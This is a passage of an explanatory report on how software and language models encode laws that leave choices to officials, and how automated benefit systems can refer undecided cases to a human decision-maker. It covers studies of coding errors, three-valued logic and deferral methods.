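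For *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected local laws from across the United States and scored about 2.2 million passages on several qualities, including how much "enforcement discretion" each one leaves to officials. To build the scorer for each quality, they had GPT-5.4 nano compare 200,000 pairs of laws and decide which law in each pair had more of it. They turned the results into a ranking of 10,000 laws and trained a smaller model to predict a law's place in it. The smaller models' predictions correlated with the rankings at between 0.82 and 0.94.

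These correlations show that the small models imitate the larger one well, but not that the larger one was right, because no lawyers labelled the laws. The measure also differs from a count of discretion points. A law scores highly if it exposes many people to enforcement and lets officials choose freely among them, and it gets the lowest score if it does not act on private parties. A vague ban on loitering would score highly, but a power to excuse late benefit claims might not, because it exposes nobody to enforcement. The scores would be more useful for finding laws that give the police wide powers than for planning a benefits system.

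Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is can also go wrong. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, wrote some rules that sounded decisive but produced disagreement in practice, and others that sounded vague but did not. A language model's direct ratings did not distinguish the two kinds. The paper's method, DELTA, did better by applying each rule to concrete cases. Raters, either people or simulated by a model, judge whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it. DELTA combines the two answers into a number from 0 to 1 and averages it across the raters. If the average for a case is *x*, the disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). An even split gives 1, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.36. The rule's overall score is the average of its disagreement scores across the cases.

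This looks like an automated two-officials test. Dong and colleagues found that scores from simulated raters correlated substantially with scores from real people, though they checked this in only one subject, university rules on speech. The method can find words whose application is disputed, such as "good reason", but it would miss some of the clearest discretion points, where the law plainly gives an official a choice. If the law lets an official accept a late claim, every rater should agree that accepting it is permitted, and the rule would score zero. Like a poll of caseworkers, the method also counts misreadings of the law as disagreement.

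### Language models that encode statutes

Other projects have models write the decision tree or the code itself, usually with people correcting the draft. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), for example, uses a single prompt to turn Article 6 of the GDPR into both plain-language if-then rules and a program, which legal experts then check and refine. The plain-language rules allow a lawyer who can't read code to notice a missing exception.

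Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, could measure accuracy unusually well because the Dutch government publishes the decision models behind a website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to recreate 95 of these models from the legal text. He could thoroughly test 58 of them by feeding the same inputs to the official version and the new one. Even when GPT-5.1 had a list of the required inputs and outputs, its versions gave the official answer in only 51 to 53 per cent of cases on average. For 19 of the 58, the best of five attempts matched the official version completely.

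Graus had switched off the language model's step-by-step reasoning, so newer models with reasoning on may do considerably better. Long sentences made the results worse, as did cross-references to other provisions in the case of generated models used to determine which rules apply to an activity. Similarity in structure was a poor guide to accuracy. One generated model, about noise from wind turbines, had nearly the same structure as the official version but gave the same answer only 30 per cent of the time.

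Models have had similar problems with the rules for public benefits. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested 2024 models on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The models converted policy to code better when the logic was simple and the prompts were detailed. In a separate test, chatbots and a model scored 2 out of 5 for completeness when asked for all of a programme's eligibility criteria at once, and 3.1 when asked about one criterion at a time. An agency using a model to look for discretion points would therefore do better to go through a statute one provision at a time.

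In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft rules from the GDPR, four others score its work, and human reviewers check samples that scored well enough. The agents did well when a right or duty depended on explicit triggering conditions. They had trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to do something, and they sometimes confused a procedural safeguard with a condition for having a right. Most of these failures came from choices about how to represent the law, so a program could run without errors and still apply the wrong rule.

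Nested exceptions are another source of error. Simpson and colleagues, whose company makes a competing rule engine, asked models to apply an invented law on spacecraft certification in which the exceptions to a requirement had their own exceptions. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions correctly. It got the other seven wrong in all ten further attempts, each time rejecting someone who qualified. A more detailed prompt reduced these wrongful rejections to four but added twenty wrongful approvals. By April the model was wrong on only 1.5 per cent of the questions, although its name had not changed. An agency that had tested the model in March would not have known about the improvement, and could miss a decline in the same way. This is a reason to have a model write rules once, for people to check and keep, instead of asking it to interpret the statute again for each case.

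Comparing several models' encodings is a promising way to find what the reviewers should look at. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, then used a logic solver to find cases on which two trees gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs of trees similar enough to compare differed on at least one case. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, then described some of these differences as short stories that a lawyer could assess.

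One story concerned software that police would use to sort people by race from images of their faces. Four models' trees classified this as a prohibited practice under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and four did not. The two groups differed in how they interpreted an exception for law enforcement, and published commentary on the Act is divided in the same way. In another case, about unfair contract terms, the models disagreed because one had mistakenly required two conditions where either was enough. A lawyer can use the first kind of disagreement to find a question of interpretation and the second to correct the code. But comparing the models does not reveal mistakes that they all share.

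The trees also don't mark discretion points. Vernie and Grabmair chose provisions with a yes-or-no legal consequence, and every condition at the bottom of a tree is either true or false. An applicant's age and an applicant's good character would look the same in this format, and it would have no place for a "may" in the legal consequence. Nine models could produce the same correct tree without any of them identifying a step that needs an official. To find those steps, someone would have to ask what determines whether each condition is met, and the models' answers would need the same legal check as a human reader's.

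## What happens when programmers settle an open question in code?

A program has to do something with every case it receives, so if nobody has marked a step as a discretion point, whatever the programmer writes there becomes the rule for everyone. Suppose the programmer who builds the online form for the invented benefit scheme has no instructions about what counts as a good reason for a late claim, and adds a menu with three options, "hospital stay", "death in the family" and "other". The program accepts hospital stays of at least 14 days and any death in the family, and rejects "other".

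The 14-day threshold now excludes someone who spent 13 days in hospital, and the program rejects a claim delayed by a house fire just as it rejects one delayed by a forgotten form, because both fall under "other" in the menu. If the hospital's letter gives no discharge date, the program might default to a stay of zero days and reject the claim. An official who misjudges a late claim affects one person, and a colleague may decide the next case differently, but the program will reject every claim marked "other" until someone changes the code. The rejection letter will probably give the missed deadline as the reason, which is true, so claimants may never learn that the law allowed exceptions.

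### One drive and 498 speeding tickets

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two other American academics presented an experiment on a law that seemed to leave no questions open. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that 52 programmers separately wrote software to find speeding offences in data from an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and gave some of the others a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

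The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports that the group enforcing the letter of the law issued 498 tickets for the 66-minute drive, while a group told to enforce its intent issued one. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour.

One reason for the spread is that the car recorded its speed continuously, so the programmers had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence. If a car takes a reading every second and stays slightly over the limit for eight minutes, its driver has committed either 480 offences or one. The correct count depends on what the law means, which a court could decide once for all drivers.

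The programmers also had to decide whether to overlook slight speeding. Police officers usually allow five to ten miles per hour over the limit before they write a ticket, and a program with a ten-mile-per-hour allowance would have issued no tickets for this drive. Whether to enforce the law against a particular driver is a discretion point, and programmers who include no allowance settle it just as firmly as those who include a generous one. Their program would also ticket drivers whom an officer might excuse. In the experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control to the speed limit.

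The students overwhelmingly said they would not want their own systems to monitor their driving. They had no legal training, and a real police force would probably give its contractors clearer instructions. The researchers recommended such instructions, along with rigorous testing.

Unclear instructions also occur outside experiments. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' time at the wheel. Computers enforce it automatically, but the text is often unclear, so programmers decide what is legal. The paper argues that such laws should be as precise as mathematics, and considers making the algorithm itself the official law. That could work well for counting driving hours, where any clear answer may be better than none. If a legislature did the same with "good reason" for a late claim, it would abolish the discretion,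 but with the advantage of doing so openly.

### Three lawyers encode the same sections

Even coders with legal training can encode the same law very differently. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded parts of the country's *Copyright Act*. In the first week, they worked on four exceptions to infringement, including fair dealing for research or study. Each coder defined a set of terms and connected them with if-then rules. The overlap between two coders averaged 4.27 per cent for terms and zero for rules.

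In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on key terms before separately encoding other sections. The overlap in terms rose to 57.64 per cent, but the overlap in rules reached only 1.01 per cent.

These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because they compare the text of the code, not its results. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, with the same outcome. After the research team tidied the names, tenses and structure, the overlap in rules was 16.85 per cent for the first week and 38.72 per cent for the second.

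Some of the remaining differences did concern the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. One of the three coders did not encode the matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard as obligations. Three people are too few to show how often such differences would occur elsewhere.

The coders noticed many of the vague phrases, such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", and marked them with an asterisk to show that a person would need to interpret them. But the asterisk was only a note to people reading the code and would not have stopped a program from running.

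### Adding a lawyer to the team

Burdon (2024) distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to the interpretive choices in coding law, which suggests that a mixed team might do better than either profession alone. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with fifteen teams. Nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a tool people could use to check whether part of the US Bankruptcy Code applied to them.

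The extract lists debts that usually survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and student loans. But a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". The list's structure is deterministic, since each debt needs its own answer, but a judge must evaluate undue hardship.

Only two of the fifteen tools handled the list correctly, one from each kind of team. Some teams thought people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so a user who also had student loans would never learn about the hardship exception. The law students generally understood the statute, but their written outlines often didn't explain how to handle people with several debts. Their partners then guessed, or followed the outline even after the law student had corrected it aloud.

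The teams dealt with undue hardship in five ways:

| What the tool did | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to decide what the phrase meant | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left out the exception | 1 | 0 |
| Used a stricter, more definite test | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

All six law students recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but five still helped turn it into a fixed test. Most US courts ask, among other things, whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan. Many of the students replaced this with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 for a household of four. One explained that users wouldn't understand the original wording and that "we won't be able to code it". Judges have cancelled loans for people above the poverty line and allow debtors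 some comforts, such as a television or a pet. With the poverty line as a cut-off, a family of four on $31,000 would fail however high its medical bills were.

An agency therefore needs software that can leave a question open, as well as a good map of its discretion points. Without such software, even a lawyer who knows that a question is open may help settle it in code, as these lawyers did, to the debtors' disadvantage.

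The computer scientists trusted the results more than the law students did. Fifteen of the nineteen said they would let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, compared with none of the law students. Two of the other four computer scientists had discussed the law at length with their partners.

Escher and colleagues warn against applying their findings to well-funded commercial projects, because the conditions were closer to those of a charity or a weekend hackathon. A government contractor would have months instead of hours, but the researchers also note that such contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to keep their bids low. Replacing the coders with language models would not guarantee agreement either, since the models encoded EU law in conflicting ways.

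### Wrong rules in American benefit systems

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron found similar problems in working government systems. She argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code, and so make policy without meaning to. One of her main examples is Colorado's public benefits system, which asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues point out that this word appeared in neither the law nor the state's administrative materials.

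American administrative law traditionally has separate safeguards for general rules and individual decisions. Before an agency makes a general rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. Before it takes away a person's benefits, it has to give them notice and a chance for a hearing. Citron argues that an automated system can both make rules and decide individual cases without either safeguard. A programmer writes what amounts to a new rule, which the public never sees, and the computer then applies it to individuals.

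A hearing may not expose the mistake. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so a reviewer could see the result but not how the computer reached it. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. An expert could explain the code to them, but courts weigh the cost of extra procedures against the benefit and would probably find an expert too expensive for a single claim.

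Automation can also influence policy before anyone writes code. In Massachusetts, technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Automation can also lead agencies to cut staff. Texas expected its new system to let it cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years, and Florida's Department of Children and Family Services shrank by 43 per cent after it automated benefits. Such cuts leave fewer people who know the rules well enough to notice when a result is wrong.

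Supporters of these systems reply that a computer applies the same interpretation of a rule in every case. This is an advantage when the rule is right, and a wrong rule is easy to correct for everyone once somebody finds the error. But a rule that exists only in code confines officials without the openness that Kenneth Culp Davis wanted.

### Do system designers take over the discretion?

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis proposed that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) restates the argument and reviews later research. It describes three stages in the history of large agencies that handle benefits, taxes and fines. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, caseworkers deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, they mostly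 enter data and check the computer's answers. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides most cases, and its designers become "the new street-level bureaucrats" although they never meet a claimant.

The designers have discretion only in Davis's sense, that they are free in practice to choose, because the law still gives an official the power to decide.

Street-level discretion could harm claimants. Dutch officials once gave women students smaller grants than men because they assumed that women could sew their own clothes. That assumption was not in any published rule either. If a programmer encoded it today, an auditor could at least find it in the code.

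By 2014 computers were deciding 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications. They also decided about 90 per cent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. These figures show how much work has moved to computers, but they are weak evidence of how much discretion has. Checking whether a child is under 18, for example, is a deterministic step, so automating it takes no judgement away from anyone.

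Changes in how people work are better evidence. A comparison of employment services in Australia and Denmark found that after automation, professionals felt more like administrators working through a screen. In Dutch traffic enforcement, self-organising teams of engineers now propose new applications and links for managers to approve. Zouridis and colleagues think the engineers' discretion has grown since 2000.

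A programmer's choice can also spread to other agencies. The Dutch tax authority's system calculates a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for means-tested benefits. If a programmer has made a doubtful choice about what counts as income, those agencies may apply it without knowing that anyone made a choice.

Other researchers disagree that discretion moves. Jorna and Wagenaar found in two Dutch cases that caseworkers kept some freedom to interpret and choose, but that computers concealed it. Reports and information systems had replaced much of the caseworkers' personal contact with lawyers, managers and policymakers. Research on inspectors showed that computers narrowed their freedom, but also that the inspectors found strategic ways to protect it.

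Both accounts can be right about different systems. A caseworker who types in the facts can still influence the result, for instance by recording a doubtful reason for lateness as "hospital stay". Dutch child benefit usually begins with a birth registration that goes to the paying agency automatically, and parents only check the prepared application. Such a system has no caseworker to exercise discretion, whether open or concealed. Zouridis and colleagues limit their claim to large agencies that make routine decisions and do not extend it to police, schools or social work.

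### Can software be an unpublished rule?

Software can restrict a decision even when an official makes it. The US Social Security Administration requires disability examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for initial decisions on claims. Its screens and required fields take the examiner through a five-step evaluation set by regulation. eCAT then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

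Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that a tool like eCAT may amount to a binding rule. The regulations set the five steps, but eCAT controls which options examiners see and the order in which they consider evidence. If the screens leave no room for a legally permissible line of reasoning, it will be missing from the explanation too. A judge then can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had a chance to use it.

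When US courts decide whether an agency should have given public notice and invited comments, they ask whether its action has a binding effect in practice. Talbert gives the example of an agency's software update that stopped examiners from inadvertently using medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency did not change the regulation.

The agency could answer that eCAT merely organises individual decisions, and that federal law exempts rules of agency procedure from notice and comment. The law also exempts "interpretative rules", which explain what existing law means. The update seems to fit this defence well, because the word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency was preventing a mistake. If the regulation never allowed examiners to use rule 204.00 in that way, they lost no lawful option. Talbert replies that the restriction is fixed before anyone opens a file and that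 examiners can't adjust it. But both points would also be true of software that encoded the regulation perfectly. The argument needs evidence that eCAT blocks reasoning the law permits, which the example doesn't provide.

Talbert's argument is stronger for the Risk Classification Assessment, software used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains immigrants. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the software could make, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half. A change with that effect would be hard to describe as mere procedure, though the agency might say that it had changed only a recommendation. In some legal systems, a restriction like this might also count as fettering, the unlawful tying of a discretion to a fixed rule.

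Requiring public comment on every software update would be unworkable, so Talbert proposes a narrower test. It would cover mandatory systems used in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, if they limit the lawful reasoning available across cases and the record a court reviews reflects that limit. Agencies would have to disclose the design features that restrict decisions, but not the source code. They would also have to consider whether major changes need notice and comment. A department running the invented benefit scheme could meet the disclosure requirement by publishing its menu of reasons for late claims and stating that the program rejects "other".

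## How can software stop and hand a case to an official?

A program can leave a question open if each step can return true, false or undecided. At a discretion point, it records "undecided" and works out whether the missing answer could change the outcome. If so, the program stops and refers the case to an official. Otherwise, it finishes the case itself.

### Working with an undecided step

In the invented benefit scheme, a claim is payable if the claimant was a resident and either claimed on time or had a late claim accepted. Only an official can accept a late claim, so that part of the rule starts as undecided. An "and" is false as soon as one part is false, and true only when every part is true. An "or" is true as soon as one part is true, and false only when every part is false. Any other combination is undecided.

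| Resident? | On time? | Late claim accepted? | Payable? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Undecided | False | Refuses the claim |
| True | True | Undecided | True | Pays the claim |
| True | False | Undecided | Undecided | Refers the claim |

The claimant in the first row lived abroad, so the result of "false and undecided" is false whatever an official thinks of the delay.

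Commercial software can already do this. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation, v1.5*, an industry standard for writing decisions as tables of rules, uses three-valued logic, with "null" as the third value. In Camunda's *feel boolean expressions*, a manual page for a rules language, "false and null" gives false, while "true and null" gives null.

The same logic can show which open questions still matter. Morris (2022), in *Using OpenFisca to Power Expert Systems in the Canadian Public Service*, encoded part of the law on Canada's Old Age Security pension. When the user entered only an age of 65, the program asked for more information, including where the person lived and whether they qualified under a social agreement with another country. Once the user entered Canada as the place of residence, the agreement no longer mattered. A citizen with twenty years' residence was eligible if living in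 Canada but only "conditionally eligible" if living in Greece, because the program could not determine whether the agreement with Greece applied. A discretion point similarly leaves a question that the claimant can't answer.

A program that works through a rule one step at a time can still refer too many cases. Suppose the scheme pays $100 to late claimants with a good reason, and a separate hardship clause pays $100 to poor claimants without a good reason. A poor late claimant gets $100 whether or not the reason is good, but a program that checks each clause separately can't decide either one, so it refers the claim. It could avoid this by running the whole rule once with each possible answer and referring the claim only if the results differ.

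*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that applies the rules for places at publicly funded secondary schools in Madrid. Most of the criteria are fixed, such as having a sibling at the school, but each school can award a few points for circumstances it chooses. At that step, the program produces one version in which the school's criterion applies and another in which it doesn't. If the result is the same in every version, it doesn't depend on the school's choice.

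Software can also calculate part of a score and leave the rest to people. Arias and colleagues imagine a scheme for places in homes for older people, in which income and health determine 90 per cent of the points and a team of professionals awards the rest. If the pass mark is 70 out of 100, someone with 72 fixed points gets a place whatever the team thinks, and someone with 55 can't get above 65, so the team only has to consider people with 60 to 69 fixed points. This works less neatly if applicants compete for a limited number of places, because the points the team gives one person can push another out of a place.

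### Ten thousand claims

Suppose 10,000 people claim the benefit. The software refuses 2,000 because they are not residents. Of the other 8,000, it pays the 7,200 who claimed on time and refers the 800 who were late to an official.

A cruder program might test for lateness first and refer a claim as soon as it reached an open step. If 10 per cent of both residents and non-residents are late, the program refers 1,000 claims, including 200 from non-residents whom the official has to refuse anyway. Those non-residents wait longer for the same answer, and some may hear that the department has excused their delay before learning that it can't pay them.

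The table's last column adds a published ground for accepting late claims, such as a hospital stay that covered the whole 28 days. If officials always accept such claims and 300 of the 800 qualify, 500 remain.

| | Whole rule before referral | Lateness first | Whole rule, plus a published ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program refuses | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Program pays | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,500 |
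| Program refers | 800 | 1,000 | 500 |

Oracle, which makes a rules engine, has as principles that the order in which information arrives must not affect the conclusion, and that changing one input should have the same effect as entering the whole case again. This matters for the 200 late non-residents. If a tribunal finds that the register was wrong about one of them, the program has to run the rule again, find the claim undecided and refer it to an official. If a clerk only corrects the address, perhaps nobody will ever consider the reason for the delay.

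### Why is the step open?

A program that records only "undecided" doesn't know who should get the case. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) separates results that are undecided because no rule applies from those where the rules contradict each other, and treats both as a reason to update the rules or the data. At a discretion point the rules and data may be complete, so neither remedy would help. The program needs a separate label for each kind of gap:

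| Why the step is open | Example | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The hospital's letter has no discharge date | The claimant or the hospital |
| The rules run out or conflict | Two regulations give different deadlines | The agency's lawyers |
| The law leaves the answer to an official | Three weeks in hospital, then twenty days at home | An official with the power to decide |

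A blank field may also mean that there is nothing to enter. *On the Semantics of "null" in DMN* (Marković, Vandevelde and colleagues, 2022) criticises the OMG standard for using null without properly distinguishing an unknown value from one that doesn't exist. A claimant who was never in hospital has no discharge date, and if a program keeps asking for one, it will never reach the question of what to do about the papers the claimant lost in a fire.

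### Defaults that answer the question by accident

Many programming tools turn a missing answer into a definite one. OpenFisca, the open-source platform that Morris used, simulates tax and benefit rules. It treats a missing yes-or-no answer as no, a missing number as zero, and a missing date as 1 January 1970. When Morris asked for someone's age without giving a date of birth, the answer was 52. If nobody has filled in "late claim accepted", the software takes the answer as no and rejects the claim. Morris avoided the problem by adding a second variable for each value to record whether it was known. Morris found the code long and risky, and advised against this approach in most cases.

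An ordinary "if" statement can have the same effect. Under the OMG standard, "if the reason is good, accept, else reject" rejects a claim when no one has decided whether the reason is good. In *FEEL if in case of otherwise*, a bug report about the rules engine Drools, Mortari complains that the engine returned null and an error where the standard required the "else" result. The standard's approach is convenient for ordinary missing data, but for a late claim the supposed bug would be safer, because an error at least gives someone a reason to look at the file.

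Database queries can miss an undecided case. According to *Ternary logic*, a page in the manual for Snowflake, a commercial database, a filter treats an unknown result as false. If a department pulls one list of claims that are payable and another of claims that are not, an undecided claim will be on neither. The claimant then gets no money and no letter, and no official knows that the claim is waiting.

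Oracle requires its engine to return "uncertain" if the rules don't cover a case. It also warns against conditions that are true only because nobody has answered a question yet. A department can check its own system by submitting test claims with each discretion point left blank and seeing whether the claims reach an official.

### What the official sees and records

The official needs to know which steps the program has settled and what is left to decide. For the claimant who filed on day 41, the screen could show that residence is settled and display the remaining question, whether there was good reason for the delay, in the law's wording. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests breaking down the factors to consider. The system should show explicitly when an official has to make the final judgement.

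The screen can also narrow an official's decision. A menu limited to "hospital stay", "death in the family" and "other" has the same fault whether an official or a claimant uses it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that badly framed questions and fields can lead to a decision without enough information, and without anyone realising it. A free-text box helps, as long as the program doesn't treat text entered there as a reason to reject the claim.

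The Madrid program goes further and sets out lawful options with reasons. When a school wanted to favour foreign students, the program found that the criterion promoted diversity and offered a place on the assumption that the school applied it. When the criterion favoured a particular ethnic group, the program rejected it as racial discrimination. The programmers had made that legal judgement themselves and written it into the code, so a school with a new criterion would still need legal advice.

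The program's answers also need careful presentation. One student had a sibling at the school, but it was unclear whether the family received a social benefit and whether the student had the required English certificate. The program found one version of the facts in which the student could get a place and another in which the student could not. An official who saw only the first result could mistake an assumption for a finding. Research would be needed to establish whether officials simply accept what the screen suggests.

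The program should accept the answer only from someone with the power to give it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to match each user's access to their delegated powers, and to record the official's reasoning at every discretion point, preferably in the system itself. "Reason not accepted" is a poor record, because a reviewer can't tell from it whether the official thought about the twenty days at home or missed the hospital's letter. In a statement of reasons, the official would typically also explain why they preferred this outcome to the alternatives. Officials can edit the statement to make it clearer, but they should not be able to alter the audit trail.

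### When nobody answers in time

A referral leads to an official's decision only if an official gets to it. If the 800 late claims arrive evenly over 50 weeks, officials receive 16 a week. Suppose they can decide only 12 a week, and the software refuses any claim that has waited 30 days. Once the wait reaches 30 days, the software will refuse about four claims a week that no official has considered. These refusals are automated decisions, even though the department's flowchart shows a referral.

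The department could instead have the software alert a supervisor after 30 days, which leaves the claim for an official to decide. It could also have the software accept overdue claims, which would be kinder to claimants but would still be an automated decision. A legislature can openly set a default, for instance by treating a long silence as a refusal so that the claimant can appeal, but a department that writes a default into the code makes that choice without the legislature.

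If a claimant misses the deadline for sending a hospital letter the department asked for, the program may be able to establish that the evidence is missing, but an official might still accept the claimant's own account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that when people could face an adverse decision for not engaging with a system, the agency must explain clearly how to engage, what will happen if they don't, and where to get help.

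Some systems decide first and let an official replace the decision later, a power called an override. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects Australian laws that authorise automated decisions to include one. It advises agencies to consider whether the power should expire and whether the official has a duty to consider using it, for instance when an applicant asks. These details matter a great deal if the first decision skips a discretion point. Suppose the software refuses every late claim and an official can replace the refusal within 60 days. A claimant's reason for being late then counts only if someone raises it in time and the official agrees to consider it. If the software instead referred late claims to an official before deciding, claimants wouldn't have to know that the law allows exceptions.

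### Automating only favourable results

Some of this risk goes away if the software can accept late claims but never reject them. In the example, it would accept the 300 that fit the published ground and refer the other 500 to an official. A wrong acceptance costs the department some money, while a wrong refusal could leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly advises more scrutiny for decisions that could seriously harm people than for those with short-term effects that are easier to reverse.

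But a decision that favours the applicant can harm someone else. A taxi licence for an unfit driver is bad for passengers, and in Madrid extra points for one child's application for a place may mean that another child doesn't get one. Even a benefit payment can harm the recipient if the department later finds it was a mistake and demands the money back. Automating only favourable results therefore works better for small payments that the department is willing to write off than for licences or scarce places. It also doesn't settle whether the law lets a computer exercise the official's power at all.

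A department could go further and stop the software from refusing anyone. The 2,000 non-residents would then go to an official too, and referrals would rise from 500 to 2,500. This could be worthwhile if the register contains many errors, but the official would only be checking addresses in the added cases.

### What an official "would always" decide

The published ground follows the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's suggestion to write down what the usual decision-maker would always decide. The advice also covers cases where the decision-maker would always be unsatisfied or would never make the decision.

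A conscientious official is unlikely to refuse a claimant who spent the whole 28 days in hospital and claimed on the day of discharge. Software can accept such claims automatically and still respect the discretion, so long as officials with the power to decide have agreed to this ground for acceptance and every other late claim still gets individual consideration. Officials must not treat a claim as weaker because it falls outside the published ground. Someone also needs to review the ground from time to time, in case a new kind of claim fits its wording but not its purpose.

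The rule replaces the discretion if officials usually, but don't always, make the same decision. Suppose they have accepted 285 of the last 300 claims from people who spent at least 14 days in hospital. Accepting all of them automatically would change the result for 15 people. Those 15 may have had something in common, such as having dealt with other paperwork from their hospital beds. The department might reasonably decide that identifying such cases isn't worth the effort, but it would then be adopting a new policy on late claims rather than recording what officials always do.

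Negative rules are riskier, because a single unexpected reason can make them produce the wrong result. A department might think that officials would never accept "I forgot" as a good reason, but a claimant might have forgotten because of undiagnosed dementia. An official could find this out by asking, whereas the program would refuse the claim, and a court might call that fettering. It is safer to use negative rules only to warn an official that a claim looks weak.

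### Referral because the software is unsure

Software can also refer a case when a right answer exists but the software may have got it wrong. Suppose a scanner reads the postmark on a claim and gives the date a 92 per cent probability of being correct. The standard way to decide whether a person should check the date is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose work on the problem dates from 1957.

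The rule is to refer a case when the expected cost of answering is greater than the cost of referring. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost *c*, and let *p* be the probability of the most likely answer. The expected cost of answering is then 1 − *p*, so the program should refer the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. Suppose a wrong date costs $400 on average and a clerk's check costs $20, which makes *c* 0.05. At 92 per cent confidence, the expected loss is 0.08 × $400 = $32, so the program should refer the claim. At 97 per cent, the expected loss is $12, so it should accept the scanner's reading.

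The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of referral vary from case to case, so a department could send more doubtful dates to a clerk when a mistake would make the claimant lose the entire benefit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only needs to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. If *c* is 0.2, for example, confidence levels of 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision.

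Even so, the scanner's confidence scores have to be roughly right. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a program's confidence scores are only estimates from data. A scanner that reports 97 per cent confidence but gets one date in ten wrong would keep claims that it should refer. To check for this, the department could run the scanner on letters whose dates it already knows.

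Chow's rule also doesn't account for how accurate the person is. A newer method, learning to defer, trains a model to compare its chance of being right with that of the person who would receive the case. If the model is 80 per cent likely to be right, it should defer to a clerk who is right 90 per cent of the time but not to one who is right 70 per cent of the time. The method can also choose among several people. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the program learned to send images to the group of human labellers most likely to recognise them.

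People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74 per cent of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when the expert is doing badly. It beat standard learning to defer on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated.

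### Why a confident prediction is not enough

All these methods assume that each case has a true answer against which to score both the model and the person. An X-ray does or doesn't show a disease, and a letter has a postmark date even if nobody can read it. A late claim has no such answer if one official could lawfully accept it and another could lawfully reject it. A developer would probably use past decisions instead, and the model would learn to predict what officials tend to do.

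If such a model gives a 97 per cent probability that an official would accept a claim, then under Chow's rule, with *c* at 0.05, the program should accept it. But the remaining 3 per cent is the chance that the model has mispredicted the official's decision, not the chance that accepting the claim would be wrong. Under the law, an official must consider this claimant's reason, and predicting the outcome doesn't meet that requirement. The step therefore remains undecided, however high the probability.

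A department can use both kinds of referral in one system. Chow's rule could determine whether a clerk checks the postmark, and that clerk would not need any power to accept late claims. If the claim turned out to be late, the three-valued rule would send it to an official, however confident the model was about the outcome.

The difference also affects what to do about tired staff. It may make sense to let the model read more X-rays when a radiologist's accuracy drops. But if an official is too tired to consider late claims properly, the department has to wait until the official has rested or give the claims to a colleague with the same power.

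## What do courts do when a discretion was not exercised?

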